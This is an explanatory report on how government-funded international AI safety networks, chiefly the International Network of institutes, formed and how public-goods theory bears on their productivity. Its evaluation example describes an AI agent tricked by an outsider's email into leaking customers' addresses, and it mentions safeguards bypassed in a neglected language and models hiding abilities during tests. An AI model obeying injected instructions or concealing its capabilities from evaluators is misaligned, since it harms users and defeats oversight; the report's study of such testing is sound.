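# Government-funded international research networks on AI safety: how they form and what keeps them productive

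## What counts as an international research network on AI safety

A government-funded international research network on AI safety is a standing arrangement through which public bodies in two or more countries test or study advanced AI systems, or fund others to do so, and share what they learn. The best known has ten members, which founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the International Network for short). Governments have also set up grant programmes, two-country agreements and expert panels that do related work.

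### What the research covers and what a national institute does

Australia's AI Safety Institute defines AI safety science as research into dependable ways of measuring, understanding and influencing what AI systems do and how they affect the world around them. This definition is broad, but in practice governments have concentrated on the most capable general-purpose models. They worry mainly that people will misuse these models, for instance to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that the models will act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot easily stop. Some of the work is closer to everyday life. The Canadian institute studies impersonation and fraud with AI-generated content, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, and the Australian one supports research on what happens when several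 AI systems interact.

A national institute is a government body that tests or studies advanced AI, whatever its official name. Names include safety institute, security institute, AI office and, in the United States, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the first three, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. All three were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate. They did research, helped to write standards and brought governments and companies together, and evaluations were central to all of this work. According to the paper, critics thought the institutes were too narrow, feared that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or doubted that they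 could stay impartial while working closely with the companies whose models they tested.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how safely it behaves. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a stranger can trick an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, into leaking customers' data. The evaluators first define what to measure, in this case how often an agent that answers email under a shop's normal settings sends a customer's home address to someone with no right to it. They then build fifty mock inboxes, each with ordinary work and one message from an outsider that contains an instruction to forward an address. Fifty matching inboxes without that message test whether the agent still does the ordinary work, because an agent that refused to answer any email would leak nothing but be useless.

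Next, the evaluators run the model ten times on each inbox, because the same model can act differently on the same input. They keep to ordinary settings because they are testing ordinary use. To find out the most a model could do, say in writing attack code, they would need elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out its best performance. With too little elicitation, the test would understate the danger.

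Scoring comes after that. A short program searches the outgoing mail for the address, and a judge model (an AI model that scores the answers or actions of another) looks for leaks the program would miss, such as an address split over two messages. Somebody also reads a sample of the transcripts to check for software faults. If the email tool had crashed in thirty of the runs, for example, the agent would have leaked nothing in those runs, and they would be wrongly scored as good behaviour.

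Say that 60 of the 500 runs with a trap end in a leak, a rate of 12 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 9 to 15 per cent. But the ten runs of each inbox tend to end the same way. In the extreme case, where all ten always do, the evaluators have in effect 50 observations instead of 500, and the interval widens to roughly 3 to 21 per cent. The evaluators report the rate with its uncertainty, the model version, the settings and the method, in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out similar principles that members of the International Network have agreed on.

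Pre-deployment access is an evaluator's access to a model before its public release, while the company can still fix faults before they reach users. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), a think tank's survey of the early institutes, listed both the British and the American institute as testing models before and after release. An institute without regulatory powers depends largely on companies' consent for such access. The Australian institute, for example, works with leading AI developers under memorandums of understanding. Several companies have now committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations, but access alone is not enough, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from it.

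### Four forms of joint work

In a network of institutes, each national institute keeps its own staff and budget, and the members run some tests together, compare methods and write shared guidance. The International Network is the current example. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to good practice. A joint testing exercise is a test that several institutes design, run or analyse together. One member acts as coordinator, organising the work for a period without a separate permanent staff. The United Kingdom took on that role in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

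In a shared grant programme, funders from more than one country agree on research questions and pay outside researchers to answer them. One example is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with partners including the Canadian institute. A national programme that accepts foreign applicants is different, because accepting them does not by itself involve another government in funding the research or choosing the questions. Canada's institute, for example, pays both Canadian and foreign experts through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

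Partners in a two-country arrangement can share more with each other than members of a larger network can. The United Kingdom and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) commits the two governments to regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and evaluation methods and to work on common standards, but only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reports are to go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links the two countries with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the International Network's ten members (the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea and Singapore) are outside that alliance, so such an arrangement could hardly cover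 the whole Network.

The experts on an international scientific assessment panel review existing research and report what researchers know and where they disagree, but they don't run tests. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and over 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. According to Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, the 2026 edition aims to give policymakers a common body of evidence without recommending particular policies.

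The four examples have overlapping memberships. Britain and Canada take part in all of them, so when the two produce something useful together, it is hard to tell which arrangement led to it.

None of these is a treaty body, which states create by binding agreement to oversee their duties under international law. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends inspectors to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Network has no inspectors, and a member that skips a joint test breaks no treaty. The Network is also not a regulator, which can order a company to hand over information or change a product and can punish it for refusing. One member, the EU AI Office, is a regulator, and CFG found in 2024 that it was the only institute with regulatory powers. Those powers come from the EU's AI Act and cover companies that offer their models in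 the EU. Other members, such as Japan and Kenya, do not gain them by belonging to the Network.

### The ten members

The International Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its founding. The European Union and France, an EU member state, are separate members.

| Member | National institute | Home ministry or agency | Year founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2025 (opened 2026) |
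| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 |
| European Union | EU AI Office | European Commission, communications and technology directorate | 2024 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security; Directorate General for Enterprise | 2025 |
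| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute (planned) | Undecided; the ICT ministry is preparing the policy | Not yet founded |
| Republic of Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2024 (from a centre of 2022) |
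| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2023 |

The founding years depend slightly on what counts as a founding. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, seven months before the institute was named. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre. The European Commission gave it to an office originally responsible for the AI Act, which is why CFG argued that the EU AI Office is not really a safety institute. INESIA brings together four older French bodies (LNE, 2025): the national metrology laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital platforms.

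The Network's members are governments, and a government can join before it has an AI safety institute, as Australia and Kenya did. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*), and the institute began work on 2 June 2026 (Digital Watch, *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*), when Australia had been a member for a year and a half. Kenya sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, to the first meeting (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*) and still has only a plan for an institute. The government's draft AI policy of July 2026 provides for one that would assess high-risk systems before they are widely deployed (Ogada, 2026, *State tightens rules on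 AI use of Kenyans' data*). In early December a Senate committee advised against proceeding with a separate AI bill until the country has a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

### What "productive" means and how to measure it

A network is productive if it yields results that its members could not easily have produced alone and that somebody uses. It can meet one of these conditions without the other. Ten institutes might run a test in ten languages but never have a developer or regulator look at the results, or they might put their names to a popular guide that one of them would have published anyway.

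Outputs such as joint tests, datasets, software, guidance and grants paid are the easiest part to measure. Use is harder to measure because the evidence is outside the network, for example with a company that fixed a fault after a joint test or a laboratory that took over a dataset. The International Network wrote its 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, who work outside both government and the company that built the model, so a fair measure of the guide's use is how many of these evaluators work differently because of it.

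The hardest thing to show is that no member could have got the result alone, because this requires estimating what the members would have done without the network. Occasionally no estimate is needed. One laboratory cannot, by definition, run an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same thing to see whether their results agree. Tests across languages are almost as clear a case, since a single institute could hire speakers of nine foreign languages, but its partners already have them.

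Shared guidance is a more doubtful case. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses US CAISI, observed that the preliminary consensus from the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025 reflected many of US CAISI's own efforts, including a draft guide to automated tests. The Network's later guide openly builds on NIST's work, so the Network may have mostly passed one member's methods to the other nine. The agreement itself still seems to be a product of the Network, because no country can agree on a common method alone, but the guide's value then depends on whether evaluators outside the United States would have followed the American document anyway.

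Counting meetings or papers settles none of this. Meetings are an input to joint work. Papers are a product, but counting them gives a blog post the same weight as a dataset that took a year to build, and the count rises with the number of members whether or not they help one another. In 2026 the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a piece on an open question that the Network had listed that February. A simple count would credit the Network with three publications, but each has a single institute as its author, and the Network may have contributed no more than the question. Araujo and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese organisations with little government involvement at the time. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website or the participants would have done the same work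 anyway.

The count can also be too low, because a joint test that leads a company to quietly repair a dangerous fault may produce no paper. Once funders reward a high count, members have a reason to split their papers and to put the network's name on work they did alone.

### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on how these networks form and what keeps them productive:

- Economic theory explains why a government might pay for safety research that benefits everyone, or wait for others to pay. It gives the direction of an incentive more reliably than its size.
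- Founding documents show what the members promised and how they meant to organise themselves, which may differ from what they did.
- From grant records one can learn who paid, how much and to whom, though little about the quality of the research.
- The networks' own experiments and guidance are the most direct evidence of what joint work yields. The members choose what to publish, however, and failures may never appear.
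- Official records of mandates, secrecy and access to models show where the members' rules collide, at least in disputes that reached the public.
- Histories of networks in other sciences cover decades, where the AI networks have only a few years behind them. How far their lessons carry over depends on how similar the work is.
- Statistical studies compare large numbers of research teams. Good teams also tend to seek each other out, so only the better designs, such as those that assign partners at random, can separate the effect of collaboration from the talent of the people in it.

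## Why governments share the cost of safety research and why they hold back

If the British institute finds that a chatbot will help a stranger plan a cyberattack, and the company that makes the chatbot fixes the fault, people are safer wherever the company offers it, though only British taxpayers paid for the test. Economists call such a benefit a public good, which Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined as something that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. Most public goods can also be shared without being used up, so one government can run a published test without making it less available to others.

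Olson argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, although many social scientists had assumed it would, much as a person acts on a personal interest. A member who will get the benefit in any case has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. If all the members reason this way, the group may get nothing, even if they agree about what they want. Olson pointed out that states have to make taxes compulsory even though they can draw on patriotism and a shared culture. Since no government can tax another, the members of an international network need some other reason to pay.

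### Who pays for a shared test

Suppose a test suite (ready-made evaluations and the software to run them) costs 10 to build and is worth 3 to each of ten governments. Together they would gain 20, but no government will build it alone, because it would pay 10 for something worth 3 to it. If they split the cost equally, each pays 1 and gains 2. Each would gain more, the full 3, if the other nine paid.

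Free-riding has a limit here because the project needs at least four governments to share the cost. If four split it, each pays 2.5 and still gains 0.5, but if only three did, each would pay 3.33 and lose. A group of four can therefore stay together, since each member knows that the project will end if it leaves. The other six governments pay nothing and gain 3 each. All ten would rather be among those six, and they may argue about it for so long that the project never starts.

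If one government instead values the suite at 12, it builds the suite alone and gains 2, and the other nine use it without paying. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice when one stops contributing, and the theory does not settle whether they will get the good. In a "latent" group, which has so many members that nobody notices a missing contribution, members contribute only if they are separately rewarded for doing so or penalized for refusing. The International Network, with ten members, is surely not latent. Whether it is privileged or intermediate depends on how much each piece of work is worth to the member that values it most.

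A privileged group still tends to get too little of the shared good. Suppose an extension of the suite to more languages costs 5 and is worth 4 to the leading government and 1 to each of the others. The group would gain 8, but the leader would lose 1 by paying alone, so it stops at the original suite. Olson's remedy is to divide the cost of each addition among the members in proportion to how much each benefits. The leader would then pay about 1.5 and the others about 0.4 each, and all ten would gain. But the members have to reveal what the extension is worth to them, and a member that understates the figure pays less.

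### The evidence from alliances

Olson and Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to states in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, paying the same price for a unit of defence. Once Big Atlantis has bought all it wants, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought on its own, so in the simplest version of the model it buys none. In a fuller version, defence spending leaves Big Atlantis with less money for other things, so it buys somewhat less defence and Little Atlantis buys a little, though still less than its proportionate share.

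They then tested the model on NATO. It predicted that larger economies would spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, and in 1964 they tended to. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its gross national product and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies also tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions (a correlation of 0.40). The evidence was weaker for foreign aid, where the correlation was 0.77 in one set of data and 0.44, not statistically significant, in another.

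A correlation of 0.49 among 14 countries is modest support. The United States also had military commitments outside Europe, which could explain part of its higher spending without any free-riding by its allies. Portugal, one of the alliance's smallest economies, spent 7.7 per cent, more than any other member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser used as an example of a purely national benefit. Forces that a country raises for its own purposes can also strengthen the alliance, and free-riding matters less where national benefits are large.

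The alliance's shared depots and pipelines provided the more persuasive test. Members paid for these by negotiated percentages, so each bore part of the cost of every addition. The article's 1960 figures imply that the United States had about 63 per cent of the members' combined national income and 74 per cent of their military spending, but paid only 37 per cent of the bill for shared facilities. The same governments divided the two costs very differently under different rules. The comparison is still imperfect, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave those countries another reason to pay.

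Work on AI safety could bring considerable national benefits. An institute that helps to build a joint test trains its own staff, learns how models behave in its country's languages and gains some standing with AI companies. A small country may therefore contribute more than its share of the common benefit would justify. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some disagreement can help an alliance, because allies that distrust one another keep larger forces. Similarly, an institute in a research network might keep more staff if it doubts its partners' results and wants to check them.

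### Total effort, the weakest member and the best effort

In the examples so far, contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other kinds of good. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good for everybody, and the largest sets the level of a best-shot good. Suppose three institutes put in 5, 3 and 1 units of effort. The group gets 9 units of the good if effort adds up, 1 if it is a weakest-link good and 5 if it is a best-shot good. One more unit from the institute that contributes least would raise the first two figures by one and leave the third unchanged.

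The incentives also depend on the kind of good. Hirshleifer found that, compared with goods that depend on total effort, the shortfall tends to be smaller when the weakest member's effort determines the result and larger when only the best effort counts. A weakest member that does less immediately reduces its own benefit, and nobody else can make up the difference. When one success is enough for everybody, each capable member would rather wait for another to pay. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in a laboratory. When subjects moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three kinds of good, and even when they had to choose simultaneously, they made some progress towards the ideal. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the experiment suggests that the kind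 of good matters.

Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, *Why cooperate?*, applied the same division to relations between states, distinguishing aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives the main examples. Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many countries, but not of every small one. Eradicating polio takes the effort of every country. One country could protect everyone from an asteroid by building a system to deflect it.

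Three products of AI safety research fit these categories fairly well, though sorting them is a matter of judgement because the theory was not about AI.

A shared benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks that different laboratories can run on different models, depends mostly on total effort. It improves with each addition, such as one member's tasks on fraud or another's tasks in Korean. No single contribution is essential, so it is easy for a member to give nothing. A network that builds benchmarks should therefore admit many members but ask each for something definite. Anomaly's review compares two environmental treaties that handled this problem differently. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and let over 150 others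 benefit without contributing. Barrett attributed the difference in results to these incentives. Anomaly objected that the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. If cost is what matters, the AI networks have an advantage, because writing test tasks is far cheaper than replacing a country's power stations.

A model's safeguards are only as strong as they are in its least protected language. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in nine languages but helps in a tenth, an attacker can ask in the tenth and translate the answer. A network therefore needs members who speak the neglected languages, however small their budgets, and richer members have a selfish reason to pay for them. This is an argument for including Kenya before it has an institute. The comparison with polio is imperfect, though, because outsiders can't vaccinate a country's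 children without its government's consent, but a British institute can hire Swahili speakers in London. Also, the companies build the safeguards, and the institutes can only show where they fail.

A decisive research result, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, depends on the best single effort, because rediscovering a published method adds little. The work needs a few strong, well-funded teams, and a wide membership doesn't help much. The danger is that every government able to pay for these teams waits for another to do so. Joint funding is one way to avoid this, because it lets several governments share a cost that none wants to bear alone.

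Each of these cases assumes that governments want the good. Anomaly criticised Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to outcomes that many people do not regard as benefits, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. The same caution applies to AI safety. A government that declines to pay for tests because it thinks the risks are exaggerated, or because it fears for its own AI companies, does not want the tests, so it is not free riding.

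### What a network gains and loses by keeping outsiders out

Nobody can withhold a public good, but a network can give its members a reason to contribute by withholding other things, such as unpublished test questions, early results or a seat at the meetings. Economists use the term "club good" for something that a group shares and can keep from outsiders. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) asked how large such a group should be. In his example of a swimming pool, each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The group is the best size when the saving from one more member just equals the harm from the extra crowding.

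The test suite can be treated like the pool. Suppose that its value to each member falls by 0.1 for every other member, because newcomers take up meeting time and increase the risk of leaks. If the members share the cost equally, each one in a network of *n* gains

3 − 0.1(*n* − 1) − 10/*n*.

This is largest with ten members, at 1.1 each. If each newcomer costs the others 0.2, the best size falls to seven. If newcomers cost the others nothing, adding members always helps, because each one reduces everybody's bill. Buchanan likewise found that, for a pure public good, any club of limited size is too small.

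The best size for the members is also smaller than the best size for everyone. With a burden of 0.1, ten members gain 11 in total and fifteen would gain 14, but each member's gain would drop from 1.1 to about 0.9. The first ten therefore have a reason to exclude five more governments, even though those five would gain more by joining than the first ten would lose. The first ten might still admit them for a higher fee.

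Whether new members make a network less useful to existing ones depends on what it shares. A published guide is no less useful when more people read it, so restricting it to members just means that fewer people benefit. Unpublished test questions are more likely to leak as more members see them. A company may then train a model on them, deliberately or not, and the model's score will reveal little about its behaviour. It therefore makes sense for the same governments to publish their methods, hold back some of the questions and share details of dangerous capabilities with only two or three partners. Olson noticed a similar pattern among companies in an industry, which want few rivals when they are trying to keep prices up but as many allies as possible when they lobby for lower taxes.

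### The cost of working together

Part of the crowding comes from the number of people who have to talk to each other. If ten members all deal directly with one another, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links. If one member coordinates and the others go through it, there are nine. An eleventh member adds ten links to the first arrangement and one to the second.

A link that exists only on paper may take no time to maintain, so counting links cannot replace measuring the time people spend. Some studies of university research have measured that time. A coordinator also creates problems. It can become a bottleneck, it may favour its own methods, and if it leaves, all nine links are lost. The coordinator's work is itself a public good for the other members, so it will probably either fall to a member with an unusually strong interest in the network or go undone.

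Smaller working groups also cut the number of links. Olson cited John James's study of a large bank, in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This doesn't prove that small size caused the action, because the bank may have chosen each group's size to suit its task. The bank's secretary told James that committees should be small for getting things done and larger for collecting points of view.

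Some forms of joint work don't invite free-riding. If nine institutes report their results in the same format, the tenth gains by using it too, because otherwise nobody can compare its results with theirs. Barrett (2016) argued in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* that states generally struggle to cooperate voluntarily but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Adopting a common format or vocabulary is mainly a matter of coordination, whereas paying for a test that others can use for free requires voluntary cooperation. Members may still disagree over whose format to adopt, since the institute that wrote it won't have to change anything.

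### Why some duplication is worth paying for

One reason governments often give for working together is to avoid duplicating work. If ten institutes each write the same software, nine have probably wasted their money. But duplication can be useful for checking results, because a second laboratory may catch what the first missed.

If one laboratory misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models, a second that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes would catch 16 of those 20. A third would catch only about 3 of the remaining 4, so the case for further checks soon weakens.

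The benefit of a second laboratory depends on its errors being independent of the first's. If both laboratories use the same judge model, and it overlooks 10 of the 100 dangerous models whoever runs it, each laboratory still misses 20, but together they miss about 11 instead of 4. Adding more laboratories with the same judge model could never bring the number below 10. Agreeing on a single method makes results easy to compare across a network, but it also gives all the members the same blind spots. One compromise is to agree on what to measure and how to report it, but have at least two institutes build their own tests and scoring.

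More checking can also produce more false alarms. If each laboratory wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, and one warning is enough to delay a release, two laboratories will delay almost 10 per cent of safe models. If both must flag a model to delay it, false alarms almost disappear, but 36 of the 100 dangerous models get through. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) examines this trade-off for organisations that must accept or reject projects, and weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost. The right number of checks depends on which mistake is worse. For a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, missing the danger is presumably much worse than a delay.

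Duplication also makes sense when research aims at one decisive result. If five teams try different approaches, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. If all five try the same approach, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Funders who want to avoid waste may push teams towards a single plan and lose most of the benefit of having five.

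### Predictions that the record could refute

On this theory, the member with the most at stake should lead. However, stakes are hard to measure. The United States has the largest economy in the International Network and most of the companies that build the most capable models, but a government may want either more or less testing because the companies are its own. Stakes can't be inferred from contributions either, because then whichever member led would confirm the theory. The measure would have to be chosen first, for example the institutes' budgets before they joined. The prediction would then fail if members with small budgets regularly organised joint tests that benefited all ten members equally. There are records of who led the joint tests.

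Those small members may well have been getting some national benefit, such as prestige or better tests in their own language, but without independent evidence of that benefit, this would be a weak defence of the theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer start from the observation that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so governments, too, may contribute more than narrow self-interest would suggest.

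Changes in contributions over time give a sharper test of free-riding. If members are free-riding, they should contribute more when a leading member cuts back, though not enough to make up the difference. If they cut back too, they were probably contributing because the leader did, which is closer to reciprocity. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that in a major war or a period of extreme insecurity, a country may keep up its own effort even as its allies do more, as Britain did when the United States mobilised after 1941. A serious AI accident might have the same effect on a network's members.

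The theory also suggests when a network is likely to stall. Work that no member values enough to pay for alone is likely to start slowly unless the members first agree how to divide the cost. A rule that all ten must consent lets each hold out for concessions, which matters more for a binding budget than for a guide that members are free to ignore. Common terms and methods are therefore likely to come sooner than pooled money. Where governments do pool money, smaller members are likely to carry more of the cost than they otherwise would if each has agreed in advance to pay a fixed percentage. It would be evidence against the theory if governments readily paid into common funds without cost-sharing rules but could not agree on how to report a test.

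## What founding documents show about how the AI networks were set up

The members of the International Network have agreed on common methods, but nothing they have published mentions a common fund. This fits the theory, which predicts that members agree on methods before they share funding. The members built the Network between 2023 and 2026 through a series of non-binding joint statements, in which they "resolve", "plan" or "intend" to do things.

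### From Bletchley to Seoul

The idea of a network dates from the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". By "frontier" they meant the most capable general-purpose models. Their reasons were that nobody fully understood what these models could do, and that the technology was changing quickly while investment in it accelerated. They described a network that would include existing and new collaborations of any size, not an organisation, so almost any joint project would have counted as part of it.

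On the second day, a smaller group went into more detail. It consisted of nine of the Network's later members (all but Kenya), Germany, Italy and leaders of ten AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). China did not take part. The UK government's record of the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's summary that the participants did not sign. According to the summary, the governments planned to develop best practices, explore staff exchanges, collaborate on research and work towards shared testing methods.

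They also sketched a division of labour in which each government would ensure that outside evaluators tested the frontier models developed in its own country. It would share the results with other countries where people would use the model, provided it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Most of the leading developers are American, so this plan would have left much of the testing to the United States and made other governments dependent on what it chose to share. The United Kingdom launched its own institute at the summit and promised to help other countries build theirs.

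Over the next six months, Japan, Singapore and the EU set up their own institutes or offices, and several governments made two-country agreements. The United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States also began a dialogue with the EU AI Office about evaluation tools, and the United Kingdom formed partnerships with Canada and France. When the governments met again in Seoul in May, these arrangements already linked some of the network's future members.

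On 21 May, the eleven governments from the testing session at Bletchley adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". This network was narrower than the inclusive one in the Bletchley Declaration, and the eleven included none of the developing countries that had been at Bletchley. The statement is an annex to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), whose participants promised more generally to support AI safety institutes and nurture networks between them.

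The Statement of Intent lists steps that the governments' cooperation "may include": sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging evaluations and datasets or creating them jointly, and setting up shared technical resources. The most sensitive steps carry a further condition. The governments would share information about models "as appropriate" and exchange evaluations "where appropriate", which leaves each of them to decide what is appropriate. Reciprocity is one of the principles of their cooperation, but they did not write a rule that a member gets only as much as it gives, which would be one answer to free-riding. They also did not set a date or a budget, or say which government would lead.

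The UK government's press release from the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), was worded less cautiously. It said the cooperation "will include" sharing information about models and monitoring incidents, which suggested that the governments had promised much more than they had.

### The first meeting in San Francisco

In September 2024 the US Commerce and State Departments called the Network's first meeting for 20 and 21 November. The meeting's purpose, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), was to bring together technical experts from each member's institute or an equivalent office and agree on priorities. So four months after the Seoul summit, the members still had to decide what the Network would work on.

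The list of members had also changed. Kenya had joined as the only African member, while Germany and Italy would take part only through the EU. Germany had no institute at the time, but that cannot have been the whole reason, because Kenya and Australia were members without one.

The ten members' institutes and offices launched the Network on 21 November. In their mission statement, which Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they called themselves "technical organisations" and affirmed the Seoul Statement, which meant keeping its limits on sharing. They described the Network as a forum for technical experts and chose four priority areas:

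- research on AI safety;
- best practices for testing and evaluating models;
- common approaches to such matters as interpreting test results;
- the inclusion of countries at all stages of development, and the sharing of information.

The United States became the first chair. The members had not yet settled how the Network would govern itself or how often it would meet, according to the American fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch…* (2024). The experts concentrated on synthetic content (text, images, sound and video that AI generates), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. Since Seoul, the members had completed a pilot joint test and agreed that a risk assessment should have six qualities, including being reproducible and actionable. Several governments and foundations had also promised research money.

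The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, gave the Network's members a deadline for further work. The United States also had its own reasons. It hoped the Network would prevent a "patchwork of global governance" that could hold back innovation. CSIS had argued, in a report that Microsoft helped to fund, that an American lead would help shape safety practices that mostly affect American companies.

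The fact sheet also announced a US taskforce, led by the US institute, to test models for national security risks. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and other US agencies. The United States thus put its most sensitive tests, such as those on nuclear and chemical weapons, under a domestic taskforce on the same day it launched the international network.

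### A new name and a new coordinator

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There they confirmed the Network's new name, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government attributed the name change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes the members' work instead of the members themselves, but it also omits the word "safety", which the United States had dropped earlier that year when it renamed its own institute.

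The announcement doesn't mention what happened to the American chair. "Coordinator" sounds like a lesser role than "chair", and the British government described the role only as helping to shape work on measurement. Keeping all ten members through a change of American government is a modest success for a network without a treaty.

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on and questions they had not settled. They planned to meet again that month at the AI Impact Summit in India to compare lessons and choose priorities for the next phase. It is unclear what they decided there. In its account of the following meeting, AISI refers to the list of open questions but does not mention India.

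The next meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Companies and civil society groups also attended. The members had just finished their first guide to good practice and planned to agree on further practices, especially for testing AI agents. They do not appear to have published anything jointly since then, though heads of government mentioned them again in a declaration in November.

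Each of these steps was timed to a summit or a conference. The fixed dates have probably helped the Network by forcing members to finish something, but they also leave its schedule under others' control. CSIS noted in 2024 that the summits were already shifting from safety towards innovation and adoption. Meeting alongside research conferences has made the Network less dependent on the summits and given it easier access to researchers.

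### How the Network works now

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network before its first meeting as more a gathering of separate entities than a single entity. It had no secretariat and no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 don't describe a secretariat or such procedures either.

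CSIS reported in 2024 that, by default, members decided by consensus or each chose whether to join a piece of work. They still seem to work this way. When participants at the San Diego meeting could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, they listed it as an open question rather than outvoting anyone.

The Network's range of topics has narrowed. Both of its 2026 statements deal almost entirely with evaluation, and neither mentions synthetic content, one of the three topics from San Francisco. Risk assessment remains a topic, but partly as a point of disagreement. In 2024 the members agreed on the qualities of a good assessment, but in February 2026 they listed as unsettled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

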